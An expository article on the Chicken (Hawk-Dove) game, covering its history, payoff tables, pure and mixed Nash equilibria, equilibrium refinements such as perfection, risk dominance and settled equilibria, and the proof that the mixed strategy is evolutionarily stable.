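# The Chicken game and the stability of its mixed-strategy equilibrium

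## The game, its payoffs and its three equilibria

Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove, is a two-player game in which each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. It is one of the smallest games for which game theory does not single out an outcome. It has three equilibria, or ways of playing in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one player stands firm and the other gives way. In the third, both players choose at random, with probabilities that follow from the payoffs, so sometimes neither gives way.

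The mixed-strategy equilibrium is the only one of the three that treats the players alike, which makes it the obvious prediction for strangers with nothing to tell them apart. Yet the players lose a good part of the payoff they could have had, and neither has much reason to stick to it. Whether behaviour that starts near this equilibrium stays there depends on who meets whom and on how the players adjust to what they see.

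### Two drivers and two animals

The best-known version of the drivers' story dates from the Cold War. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) described a sport he knew of only by hearsay. Two drivers in very fast cars head towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line down the middle. If one swerves first, the other shouts "Chicken!" and the driver who swerved becomes an object of contempt. If neither swerves, both die. Russell thought that the governments of East and West had taken up the same sport under the name of brinkmanship, a word he credited to the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He complained that people thought the game decadent and immoral when boys played it, though the boys risked only their own lives, while each side admired its own statesmen for playing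 it with the lives of hundreds of millions.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the strategic problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), before it was called Chicken. He imagined two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one, and asked which would back up. One driver backs up because he thinks the other will not, the other does not because he thinks the first will, and this chain of expectations has, in Schelling's words, "no resting place". His solution was for one side to give up, visibly and irreversibly, its freedom to retreat. For example, if a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and he can bind himself to pay no more than $16,000, the seller must take that price or lose the sale.

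The tactic works only if the other side learns of the commitment in time. Schelling also considered two parties bargaining by letter, each of whom may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If both do, they are committed to incompatible positions. The standard game of Chicken resembles this case because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. By 1966, when Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published *The Game of Chicken*, the story had become a payoff table that experimenters could show to people. The game is also still used to model political conflict. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a version of Chicken that unfolds over time, and they attribute the renewed interest in brinkmanship to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to talk of conflict between the United States and China.

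The two animals came from a puzzle in biology. Males of one species who fight over mates or territory seldom use their weapons fully. Many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but refrain from attacking an opponent that has turned away and exposed its side. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to explain this restraint by its benefit to the individual animal. They simulated 2,000 contests on a computer for every pairing of five fighting strategies, with 60 points for winning, a loss of 100 for serious injury, and smaller amounts for scratches and for time saved. Their "Hawk" always fights dangerously until it is seriously hurt or its opponent leaves, while their "Mouse" never fights dangerously and retreats at once from an opponent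 that does.

Hawk and Mouse alone make a game of Chicken. A Hawk averaged 80.0 points against a Mouse and −19.5 against another Hawk, while a Mouse averaged 19.5 against a Hawk and 29.0 against another Mouse. Neither strategy could take over, because a lone player of either one outscores the opponents around it. Maynard Smith and Price were more interested in Retaliator, a strategy that fights by the conventions until the opponent breaks them and then hits back.

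The term "dove" came from politics. In a 1997 recording, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith recalled inventing the Hawk-Dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was popular. His visit came just after Price had submitted a long manuscript on retaliation to *Nature*. According to Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith saw its merits but could not recommend a paper of that length, and later found that Price had never published it. The two then wrote it up together. Maynard Smith said in a companion recording, Web of Stories' *Publishing a paper with George Price*, that this took about three years, partly because Price wanted more mathematics and partly because some of the problem could be solved only by simulation, so Maynard Smith had to teach himself to program. By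 the time of his 1982 book, the dove had replaced the mouse. A review of the book, the London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games*, gives simple definitions: a hawk fights dangerously, and a dove fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk.

The payoffs are the same for drivers and animals, but an equilibrium means something different in each case. Maynard Smith described classical game theory as the study of what a reasonable player would do against a reasonable opponent. An animal is "probably as thick as two planks", so for animals he wanted to know which behaviour would persist once nearly all of them had it.

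### The payoffs

In both stories, each player chooses between two actions, Hawk (stand firm) and Dove (yield). Each player ranks the four possible outcomes, from best to worst, as winning (Hawk against Dove), both yielding, yielding alone, and crashing (Hawk against Hawk). Any game with payoffs in that order is a game of Chicken. The sizes of the gaps between the payoffs affect only the mixed-strategy equilibrium.

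Biologists usually define the payoffs using the value V of the contested resource and the cost C of a fight. When two Hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or bearing C, for an average payoff of (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change anyone's choice. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) uses V = 12 and C = 18 in a laboratory experiment and adds 3 to every payoff. That game is the running example. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

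| | Column plays Hawk | Column plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Hawk** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| **Row plays Dove** | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

The payoffs measure how much a player values each outcome and already reflect the player's attitude to risk, so a player who is unsure what will happen wants the highest expected payoff.

C must be greater than V for the crash to be the worst outcome. If C were smaller than V, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which yielding alone is the worst outcome and each player does best to play Hawk whatever the other does.

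### The two pure equilibria

A best reply is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other does. If Column plays Hawk, Row's best reply is Dove, which earns 3 rather than 0. If Column plays Dove, Row's best reply is Hawk, which earns 15 rather than 9. Column faces the same payoffs, so each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's action.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced the idea for games of any size, assuming that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating. In the running example, Hawk-Hawk is not an equilibrium because either player gains 3 by switching to Dove, and Dove-Dove is not one because either gains 6 by switching to Hawk. At Hawk-Dove, Row would fall from 15 to 9 by switching and Column would fall from 3 to 0, so neither switches. The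 same holds for Dove-Hawk with the players exchanged. Hawk-Dove and Dove-Hawk are therefore the two pure equilibria. Both are strict, meaning that a player who changed action alone would lose by it.

Row prefers the equilibrium that pays Row 15, and Column prefers the one that pays Column 15. Such a disagreement does not matter in games that Nash called solvable, in which the players can each pick a strategy from any equilibrium and the resulting combination is always an equilibrium. Two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss meet this condition. Chicken does not meet it, because if Row and Column each play their part of the equilibrium they prefer, they both choose Hawk and crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

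When a game has several equilibria, one response is to apply a refinement, an extra condition meant to discard equilibria that are not credible predictions. A refinement is useful in the last of the simple examples in Nash's paper, where both players get 1 if each picks the first of two actions, and both get 0 otherwise. Both picking the second action is an equilibrium, since neither can improve on 0 by switching alone. But neither has a reason to stay there, and any chance that the other will pick the first action is a reason to switch. Nash labelled it "an example of instability". The two pure equilibria of Chicken do not have this weakness. Row and Column may disagree over which one to play, but at either, each would lose by switching alone.

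### The mixed equilibrium

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as 1/4 to Hawk and 3/4 to Dove. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, and that at least one equilibrium respects whatever symmetry the game has. The players in Chicken are interchangeable, but exchanging them turns Hawk-Dove into Dove-Hawk, so neither pure equilibrium is symmetric. Chicken must therefore have another equilibrium that is.

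Nash's paper also shows how to find the mixed equilibrium. A player who mixes earns the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. That average can equal the highest payoff only if every action played with positive probability earns that payoff. In equilibrium, then, a player puts probability only on best replies, so a player who mixes Hawk and Dove must earn the same from both.

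Suppose that Column plays Hawk with probability q. Row's two actions then earn, on average:

- Hawk: 0 × q + 15 × (1 − q) = 15 − 15q
- Dove: 3 × q + 9 × (1 − q) = 9 − 6q

Hawk and Dove give Row the same expected payoff when 6 = 9q, so q = 2/3. By the same calculation, Column is willing to mix only if Row also plays Hawk with probability 2/3. When both do so, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. In terms of V and C, Hawk's advantage over Dove is (V − Cq)/2, which is zero when q = V/C. In this game, V/C is 12/18.

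Hawk earns 6 more than Dove against a Dove (the temptation) and 3 less against a Hawk (the danger). Because the temptation is twice the danger, the two strategies earn the same on average when the opponent is twice as likely to play Hawk as Dove, which makes the probability of Hawk 2/3. For any payoffs in the Chicken order, the equilibrium probability of Hawk is the temptation divided by the sum of the temptation and the danger. With the averages from the 1973 simulation, the temptation is 51 points and the danger 39, so a contest confined to Hawk and Mouse would balance with Hawk at 51/90, or about 57 percent.

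A graph of the players' best replies shows that there are no further equilibria. The graph is a square, with Row's probability of Hawk on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical, each running from 0 to 1. When Column plays Hawk less than two thirds of the time, Row should play Hawk for certain, so Row's path starts in the bottom right corner and climbs the right-hand edge. At a height of 2/3 Row is indifferent and any probability will do, so the path crosses horizontally to the left-hand edge. Above that height Row should play Dove, so the path climbs the left-hand edge to the top left corner. Column's path starts in the top left corner and runs along the top edge until Row's probability is 2/3, where it drops vertically to the bottom edge and then continues to the bottom right corner.

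The two paths meet at exactly three points. One is the bottom right corner, where Row plays Hawk and Column plays Dove, and another is the top left corner, where the roles are reversed. The third is inside the square, at (2/3, 2/3), where Row's horizontal stretch crosses Column's vertical one. Along each stretch, that player is indifferent between Hawk and Dove, which explains most of what is strange about the mixed equilibrium.

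The mixed equilibrium is also inefficient. Putting q = 2/3 into either line above gives each player an expected payoff of 5, whereas two Doves would get 9 each. The difference comes from crashes, which happen when both players choose Hawk. A crash has probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and leaves both players with nothing, while every other outcome gives them a total of 18 points. The expected loss is therefore 8 points, four ninths of the total, or 4 points per player. Both pure equilibria avoid this loss, but unlike the mixed equilibrium they are unfair, giving one player 15 and the other 3. Oprea and colleagues chose these payoffs because they wanted a hard test, in which people would dislike something about each predicted outcome.

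Making a crash worse does not increase the waste. If C doubles from 18 to 36, a crash gives each player −9 instead of 0. At the new mixed equilibrium, each plays Hawk with probability 1/3 and gets 7. Crashes do twice as much damage but happen a quarter as often, so both players are better off than when a crash was milder. Deterrence relies on similar reasoning, but the players benefit here only if they actually settle at the new mix.

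### What is odd about the mixed equilibrium

If Column plays the equilibrium mix, Row earns 5 from Hawk, 5 from Dove and 5 from any mixture of the two. Row therefore neither gains nor loses by playing the equilibrium probability of 2/3 rather than tossing a coin or always playing Hawk. The probability has to be exactly 2/3 only because Column would otherwise prefer one action to the other. In a pure equilibrium, by contrast, a player who switches actions alone earns less.

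One reply is that no individual has to randomize. Sigmund quotes a then-unpublished passage from Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis as an early sign of evolutionary game theory. In what Nash called the "mass action" interpretation, the players come from large populations, need not understand the game, and learn from experience which strategies succeed. The mixed strategy then describes the average behaviour of a population, in which two thirds of the members might play Hawk every time and one third Dove every time. Maynard Smith and Price found a random equilibrium in a related contest, where the animal prepared to persist longer wins. They also allowed for either possibility: the population might contain fixed types in the right proportions, or individuals whose behaviour varied from contest to contest.

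Treating the probabilities as shares of a population makes the mixed equilibrium easier to believe in, but doesn't explain what keeps the population there. At the equilibrium, every member still earns 5 from either action. If the share of Hawks drifts to 70 percent, whether it returns depends on whether row and column players come from one population or two. John Harsanyi addressed the indifference differently. In his account, small private variations in each player's payoffs give almost everyone a definite preference, and the probabilities describe only what an opponent can foresee.

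The same indifference also has the odd effect that when one player comes to value the prize more, the other plays Hawk more often. Column's probability of Hawk must make Row indifferent, so it depends only on Row's payoffs. Suppose the prize becomes worth 15 to Row but remains worth 12 to Column. In the mixed equilibrium, Row still plays Hawk with probability 2/3, because Column's payoffs have not changed, while Column's probability of Hawk rises to 15/18, or 5/6. Row now takes the prize unopposed one time in nine. Column does so five times in eighteen, which is two and a half times as often, despite valuing the prize less. Row's average payoff falls from 5 to 4.25, even though the only change in Row's payoffs is that the prize is worth more.

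Raising the cost of a fight has a similarly counterintuitive effect. If the cost doubles to 36 for Row alone, Column's probability of Hawk drops to 1/3, even though Column might be expected to press the advantage. Row's probability stays at 2/3, and Row's average payoff rises to 7. Schelling had warned that strength and the capacity to bear losses are not always assets in a bargain, but his mechanism was the ability to commit oneself visibly to a course of action, which plays no part here. The algebra is correct about which probabilities are consistent with each other. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how Column would come to play Hawk more often the day after the prize went up, when Column's own payoffs have not changed, and a forecast of what people would do needs that explanation.

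In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium mix guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, someone who plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent. The equilibrium mix in Chicken gives no such guarantee. Against an opponent who is certain to play Hawk, a player who uses it gets 0 two thirds of the time and 3 the rest of the time, an average of 1. Playing Dove would earn 3 against that opponent and at least 3 against any other.

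How much this matters depends on what a player believes about the opponent. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability q, the equilibrium mix earns 13 − 12q on average and Dove earns 9 − 6q. These are equal at q = 2/3. Above that, Dove earns more, and once q exceeds 5/6 the equilibrium mix averages less than the 3 that Dove guarantees. Hawk's payoffs also vary much more, from 0 to 15, while Dove's range from 3 to 9. Oprea and colleagues name risk aversion as one reason why subjects might play Hawk less often than the theory predicts, if the points they earn do not already reflect it.

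Caution does not settle the game either. If both players reason this way and choose Dove, they get 9 each, far more than they would expect in the mixed equilibrium. But either player could get 15 by switching to Hawk if the other still plays Dove, so a player who expects the other to be cautious does better by playing Hawk.

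## Refinements based on mistakes, symmetry and convention

The payoffs of Chicken give no reason to prefer any one of its three equilibria. Caution does not settle the choice either, because a player does better by not being cautious if the other player is. From the 1970s onwards, game theorists proposed many refinements to narrow such choices. Some discard any equilibrium that rare mistakes would upset, some select a single equilibrium for every game, and some keep only what a group of people could settle into as a convention. The mixed equilibrium passes the tests based on mistakes, is the solution selected under the best-known selection theory, and fails the tests based on convention.

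### Small mistakes

Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfection in 1975, and it is most useful for ruling out threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose that Row moves first in the running example and Column sees Row's choice before replying. Column could plan to play Hawk whatever Row does. If Row believes this, Row's best reply is Dove, so Column earns 15 and never has to carry out the threat. This is an equilibrium, but the threat is not credible, because if Row did play Hawk, Column would get 3 by yielding and 0 by playing Hawk. Selten's remedy was to suppose that players sometimes make mistakes, so that every action has some small probability. If Row plays Hawk by accident even one time in a thousand, Column does better with a plan to yield on those occasions, and the equilibrium disappears. The only remaining outcome is that Row plays Hawk and Column yields.

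An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is a best reply both to the other's strategy and to every member of at least one sequence of slightly faulty versions of it. Each faulty version must give every action a positive probability, and the faults must shrink to zero along the sequence.

When the players choose simultaneously, the mixed equilibrium meets this condition because it already gives both actions positive probability, so the sequence can simply repeat the equilibrium. The pure equilibria also meet it. At Hawk-Dove, if each player plays the wrong action one time in a hundred, Row still expects more from Hawk (14.85) than from Dove (8.94), and Column still expects more from Dove (3.06) than from Hawk (0.15).

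Perfection does not restrict which slips are more likely, so an odd pattern of slips can make a bad equilibrium perfect. Roger Myerson showed this in 1978, starting with a game in which both players get 1 if each picks the first of two actions and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second action is an equilibrium, but it is not perfect, because any chance that the opponent slips makes the first action better. Myerson then gave each player a third, ruinous action. If one player picks it, both get −9 when the other picks the first action and −7 when the other picks the second or third. If players slip to the first and third actions equally often, the second action becomes the best reply, because it loses less when the opponent slips to the third. Adding an action that nobody would choose therefore makes the bad equilibrium perfect.

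Properness, which Myerson introduced in the same paper, fixes this problem by requiring worse mistakes to be much rarer than milder ones. For a small number ε, if one action earns less than another against the opponent's strategy, its probability may be at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of strategy pairs that satisfy this rule as ε shrinks to zero. In the enlarged example, mistaken plays of the ruinous action become so rare that the first action is again the better reply. At the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, Hawk and Dove both earn 5, so neither is a mistake and properness does not rule out the equilibrium.

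Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens went further in 1986. Their strategic stability requires robustness to every pattern of small mistakes, where perfection needs only one. A stable set is a smallest closed set of equilibria such that, however the players slip, the game with slips still has an equilibrium close to the set, provided the slips are rare enough. The mixed equilibrium meets this condition on its own. If a fraction δ of a player's choices are slips, and a slip lands on Hawk with probability s, the player's overall probability of Hawk is 2/3 when the intended probability is

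(2/3 − δs) / (1 − δ).

For any s, this is a valid probability as long as δ is no more than one third. For example, if 3 percent of choices are slips and all of them land on Dove, the players must intend Hawk about 68.7 percent of the time. Small changes in the payoffs also have little effect. If the temptation to play Hawk against a Dove rises from 6 to 6.1 for both players, the equilibrium probability of Hawk rises from 66.7 to 67.0 percent.

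Much of the literature on refinements is about the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Its results carry over to Chicken because the two games have the same best replies. Subtracting 9 from both of a player's payoffs against Dove does not change which action is better. Doing this for both players and listing Column's actions in the opposite order turns the running example into a battle of the sexes.

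| | Column plays Dove | Column plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Hawk** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Dove** | 0, 0 | 3, 6 |

In his survey *Strategic equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) notes that the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes is a stable set by itself under every definition of stability he covers. This leniency extends to games with more than two actions. In *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium*, Du (2026) writes that perfect, proper and stable equilibria "have no bite in generic normal-form games", which are games in table form whose payoffs contain no coincidental ties.

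The formula for slips shows why such tests are so easy to pass. When Column starts to slip towards Dove, Column has to compensate to keep Row indifferent, but gains nothing by doing so because every mixture earns Column the same. The tests establish only that there is still an equilibrium near the old one. They don't establish whether the players would have any reason to move to it, which is the point in doubt for the mixed equilibrium.

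### One solution for every game

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten took on the more ambitious task of selecting one equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game. As van Damme reconstructs it, their theory follows from three postulates. The recommendation should be unique, no player should want to depart from it, and it should depend only on the game's mathematical structure, whatever the setting in which people play it.

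For Chicken, these postulates select the mixed equilibrium without any calculation. The table treats Row and Column alike, so a recommendation that depends only on the table must give both players the same strategy, and the mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium that does.

The detailed procedure reaches the same answer through risk dominance, a comparison of how risky two equilibria are. For a game with two actions per player and two strict equilibria, the comparison multiplies the losses that the two players would each incur by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. At Hawk-Dove, Row would lose 6 and Column 3, for a product of 18. At Dove-Hawk, the losses are 3 and 6, and the product is again 18, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. On the square of best replies, each pure equilibrium is the best choice for both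 players over an area of 2/9. Over the remaining 5/9, the players either both prefer Hawk or both prefer Dove.

Harsanyi and Selten also defined risk dominance for larger games, based on the players' possible initial beliefs. Row is unsure which pure equilibrium Column has in mind. Column knows this but doesn't know what probability Row assigns to each equilibrium, so Column treats every probability as equally likely. Row will play Hawk if Row believes the chance that Column yields is above 1/3. Column therefore expects Hawk from Row with probability 2/3, and by the same reasoning Row expects Hawk from Column with probability 2/3. These initial expectations match the mixed equilibrium, so they favor neither pure equilibrium.

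Another possible tie-breaker is payoff dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten ranked above risk dominance. It favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, but here the equilibrium that is better for Row is worse for Column. When neither criterion separates the candidates, the theory replaces them with the result of a "tracing procedure", which starts from the average of the tied equilibria and adjusts the players' expectations until they are consistent. In Chicken, the average has each player choosing Hawk half the time. Each player then gives weight t to the other's planned strategy and 1 − t to this starting guess, and t rises from 0 to 1.

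At t = 0, Hawk earns 7.5 and Dove earns 6, so both players plan to play Hawk. As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's plan, and the perceived probability of meeting a Hawk rises to (1 + t)/2. At t = 1/3 this probability reaches 2/3, and both players become indifferent between Hawk and Dove. The path then splits into three branches. Two lead to the pure equilibria, and both players mix along the third. Harsanyi and Selten resolved such splits by adding a small penalty for probabilities close to zero, which leaves a single path. The game and the starting guess are both symmetric, so that path must treat the players alike and therefore follows the mixed branch. Along it, the probability of Hawk is 1/2 + 1/(6t), which falls from 1 at t = 1/3 to 3/4 at t = 2/3 and 2/3 at t = 1.

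All this depends on an exact tie, which a very small asymmetry breaks. Suppose the prize is worth 12.1 to Row and still 12 to Column. Row's temptation to play Hawk against a Dove is half the prize, or 6.05. Row's danger in playing Hawk against a Hawk is half the difference between the fight cost and the prize, or 2.95. Column's temptation and danger are still 6 and 3, so the products are now 6.05 × 3 = 18.15 at Hawk-Dove and 2.95 × 6 = 17.7 at Dove-Hawk. The recommended solution jumps from a symmetric mixture to Row playing Hawk for certain and Column playing Dove.

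The direction of the jump makes more sense than the mixed equilibrium's response to the same change. When the prize is worth 15 to Row, Column takes it unopposed two and a half times as often as Row in the mixed equilibrium. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which Row always takes it, because the product of the players' deviation losses is 22.5 there and 9 in the equilibrium where Column takes it. If instead the fight cost doubles for Row alone, the products are 18 and 72, and Row yields. Risk dominance thus favours the player who values the prize more or would lose less in a fight.

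The size of the jump is harder to defend. To tell which solution applied, people would need to know one another's payoffs to within a tenth of a point, and they seldom do. Van Damme reports similar jumps in a model of bargaining over a work of art that may be a forgery, where Werner Güth and Selten admitted they had no plausible intuition for them. However, Hans Carlsson and van Damme derived risk dominance from a different assumption, that players observe the payoffs with a little noise. Their result gives the criterion some independent support, though it does not help when the products tie.

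There is also a dispute about whether a game's solution should depend on what came before it. Suppose that Row can take a guaranteed 10 points instead of playing the running example with Column. Under Harsanyi and Selten's postulates, this option does not change the game's solution, so Row expects 5 from playing and takes the 10. If Row plays anyway, Column must conclude that Row has made a mistake, and should still play the mixed strategy. But Column could instead reason that Row must be hoping for the 15 that Hawk earns against Dove, since Dove never earns Row more than 9. Column should then play Dove, and Row, foreseeing this, should turn down the 10.

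Game theorists call this second line of reasoning forward induction, and Kohlberg and Mertens's stability concept supports it. Stability rules out none of the equilibria when Chicken is played by itself, but it rules out the mixed equilibrium when Row has given up a sure 10 to play. If Column has the option instead, the same argument favours Column. Van Damme, who makes the point with the battle of the sexes, considers both approaches coherent but incompatible with each other, and leaves the choice to the reader. A theory that takes the history of a game into account must accept both pure equilibria as possible solutions, because different histories lead to different ones.

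### What could become a convention

At a strict equilibrium, each player's action remains the best reply even if the player is slightly unsure what the other will do. At Hawk-Dove, this holds until the other's probability of Hawk crosses 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium that probability is exactly 2/3, so the slightest change in a player's belief about it leaves only one best reply. If Row thinks that Column will play Hawk 66 percent of the time, Row's only best reply is Hawk, and at 67 percent it is Dove.

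Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet built this difference into their persistent equilibria (1984). They considered pairs of strategy sets, one for each player, with no gaps in either set. A pair is absorbing if, against any strategies in or near it, each player has a best reply inside it. An equilibrium is persistent if it lies in an absorbing pair that contains no smaller absorbing pair. Hawk-Dove is absorbing by itself because of the margins just described. The mixed equilibrium is not, even if the sets are widened to include every probability of Hawk between 60 and 70 percent, because the best reply to 65 percent is to play Hawk for certain, which is outside the sets. Any absorbing pair that contains the mixed equilibrium must include certain Hawk, certain Dove and everything in between for both players. That pair also contains Hawk-Dove, a smaller absorbing pair, so the mixed equilibrium is not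 persistent.

Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull (1991) made a similar idea easier to apply by working with blocks, which give each player a non-empty list of actions. A block is a curb set, short for "closed under rational behaviour", if it contains every best reply to any belief that the opponent will stay within the block. With two actions per player, Chicken has nine possible blocks, but only three are curb sets: Hawk for Row with Dove for Column, the reverse, and the full game. A block that allows Row both actions but Column only Dove fails, for example, because Column might expect Row to play Dove, and the best reply to that is Hawk, which the block does not allow.

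In *Tenable Strategy Blocks and Settled Equilibria*, Myerson and Weibull (2015) relaxed this requirement. They imagine a large population for each role in a game, in which nearly everybody considers only the conventional actions in a block and a few people consider others. A block is tenable if, whenever these populations are in equilibrium, nobody could do better with an action outside the block. A settled equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium within a smallest tenable block.

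Unlike curb sets, tenable blocks require beliefs to be correct. If Row's population considers both actions and nearly all of Column's population considers only Dove, Row's population will play Hawk, so Column has no reason to consider Hawk. The block is therefore tenable, although it is not a curb set. The nine blocks compare as follows.

| | Column considers Hawk only | Column considers Dove only | Column considers both |
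|---|---|---|---|
| **Row considers Hawk only** | neither | curb and tenable | tenable |
| **Row considers Dove only** | curb and tenable | neither | tenable |
| **Row considers both** | tenable | tenable | curb and tenable |

Seven blocks are tenable, but the smallest are the same two as before. The mixed equilibrium uses both actions of both players, so only the block in the bottom right corner contains it, and that block contains smaller tenable ones. Myerson and Weibull also define a finer version of tenability, in which the few unconventional players are much more likely to consider more actions than fewer. The two versions are equivalent in games without coincidental ties, so the finer one gives the same results for Chicken.

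Although all these concepts agree about Chicken, more than one is needed because persistent equilibria and curb sets can change when the game changes in ways that should not matter. Suppose that after a crash the players must also call heads or tails at the same moment, and that Row wins 4 points from Column if the calls match and loses 4 if they differ. With optimal play, this side game is worth 0 to each player, so a crash is still worth 0 on average. But a Column who normally yields, and who comes to believe that Row will play Hawk and call heads, can now play Hawk, call tails and earn 4 rather than 3. Following such best replies brings in every action for both players, so the smallest absorbing pair is the whole game and the mixed equilibrium now counts as persistent.

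Myerson had objected to persistent equilibria on similar grounds. According to *On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020), he set them aside in the 1990s because they violate invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same strategic game should have the same solutions. The concept of settled equilibrium handles the side game better. In equilibrium no player can predict the other's call well enough to profit from it, so yielding to a Hawk is still best and the mixed equilibrium is still unsettled.

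The mixed equilibrium fails even when it is made into a single action, so its use of two actions isn't the only reason it fails under a definition that favours small blocks. Myerson and Weibull show how to make this change by adding the mixed strategy to a game as an action in its own right. In Chicken, the new action would be to roll a die, play Hawk on a one to four and play Dove otherwise. Both players rolling the die is then an equilibrium with a single action each, the smallest possible block. It still isn't tenable. If one row player in a hundred considers only Hawk and the rest roll the die, Row's population plays Hawk 67 percent of the time. Column then earns 4.98 from Dove and only 4.96 from rolling the die.

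The definitions of persistent and settled equilibria depend only on whether another action is better, however slight the gain. Here the incentive to give up the die is only two hundredths of a point, which real people might not notice, whereas a player who deviates from a pure equilibrium loses 3 or 6 points. So the case against the mixed equilibrium as a convention is mainly that people have no reason to stick to it, rather than that they have a reason to leave.

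### Conventions need roles

A convention in Chicken has to be asymmetric, since one player must stand firm and the other yield. Players can follow a convention such as "Row plays Hawk" only if they know which of them is Row. Two strangers with nothing to tell them apart cannot follow it, even if both know the convention and want to.

If players have no roles, a convention must give both of them the same list of actions, so only the blocks on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right are available. Neither the block where both play Hawk nor the one where both play Dove is tenable. That leaves the full game, whose only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one. The reasoning therefore supports the mixed equilibrium in this case, although it rejects that equilibrium when players have roles.

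This makes Chicken a harder case than the examples these authors use to introduce their ideas. *Nash blocks* (Wikman, 2021) starts with a game in which both players get 1 if they choose the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Its mixed equilibrium is perfect, proper and stable, but Wikman finds it unreasonable that people would not learn over time to coordinate on one side. "Everybody keeps left" is a convention that strangers can follow. Turning Chicken into such a coordination game requires reversing the order of Column's actions but not Row's, which presupposes a way of telling the two players apart.

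Myerson's reply, as Govindan and colleagues summarise it, is that even people who meet only once are usually playing a game that others in their society have played many times before, and that those earlier encounters shape what the two expect of each other. He therefore treated equilibria as cultural norms. He called an equilibrium sustainable if it could become a norm in some society, and judged that the pure equilibria of the battle of the sexes are sustainable but the mixed one is not. Familiar encounters also tend to give the players different roles. When two cars meet on a narrow hill road, one is going up and the other down, and a rule that the car going down gives way works even if both drivers are equally rushed.

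Harsanyi and Selten would not accept such a rule as part of the solution unless the direction of travel appeared in the description of the game. The disagreement is about the purpose of game theory. A theory meant to tell two rational players what to do when they have only the payoff table cannot use hills or customs. Myerson and Weibull concede that the mixed equilibrium may be a reasonable prediction when rational players meet once without any cultural, historical or social context. They add that common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality rules out neither action, since each is a best reply to some belief that a rational player could hold. They claim, however, that the mixed equilibrium becomes very unlikely once people often play the game in a familiar setting.

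That claim concerns many encounters, but blocks and best replies do not describe how a society moves from one pattern of play to another. Van Damme thought persistence might be more relevant to learning and evolution than to the deductions of rational players, and he pointed to a learning model by Sjaak Hurkens in which play eventually settles into a persistent set. In Chicken, where play settles depends on whether the learners have roles. Myerson and Weibull assume that they do, drawing row players from one population and column players from another.

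## One population: why mixing is stable

Suppose that everyone belongs to one population, any member may meet any other, and no roles distinguish them. The mixed equilibrium is then much more stable than its performance under equilibrium refinements suggests. If the population plays Hawk more often than in equilibrium, Hawk earns a lower payoff than Dove. The frequency of Hawk then falls, either because members notice the difference and switch to Dove or because those who play Dove leave more offspring.

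### Resistance to rare strategies

Maynard Smith and Price asked whether a strategy that nearly everyone uses could hold out against a rare newcomer. They called a strategy that can do so an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. A strategy is an ESS if it meets two conditions against every alternative:

1. Against the ESS, the alternative earns no more than the ESS does.
2. If the two earn the same against the ESS, then the ESS earns more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

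The first condition matters most because a rare newcomer nearly always meets residents. The second applies when a newcomer does exactly as well as the residents. Such newcomers can still become more common by luck, and once they often meet each other, their payoffs in those meetings affect whether they keep spreading.

Neither pure action is an ESS in Chicken. In a group of Hawks, a lone Dove earns 3 while the Hawks earn 0 from each other. In a group of Doves, a lone Hawk earns 15 while the Doves earn 9.

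The mixed strategy meets the first condition only by a tie, since every strategy earns 5 against it, so the proof depends on the second condition. Let the newcomer play Hawk with probability q. Against such an opponent, Hawk earns (V − Cq)/2 more than Dove. The resident plays Hawk with probability V/C and the newcomer with probability q, so the resident's advantage is the difference between these probabilities times Hawk's advantage:

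(V/C − q) × (V − Cq)/2 = (C/2)(V/C − q)²

This square is positive unless the newcomer plays the resident strategy, so the mixed strategy is an ESS. King (2019) gives the same proof in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, with slightly different notation.

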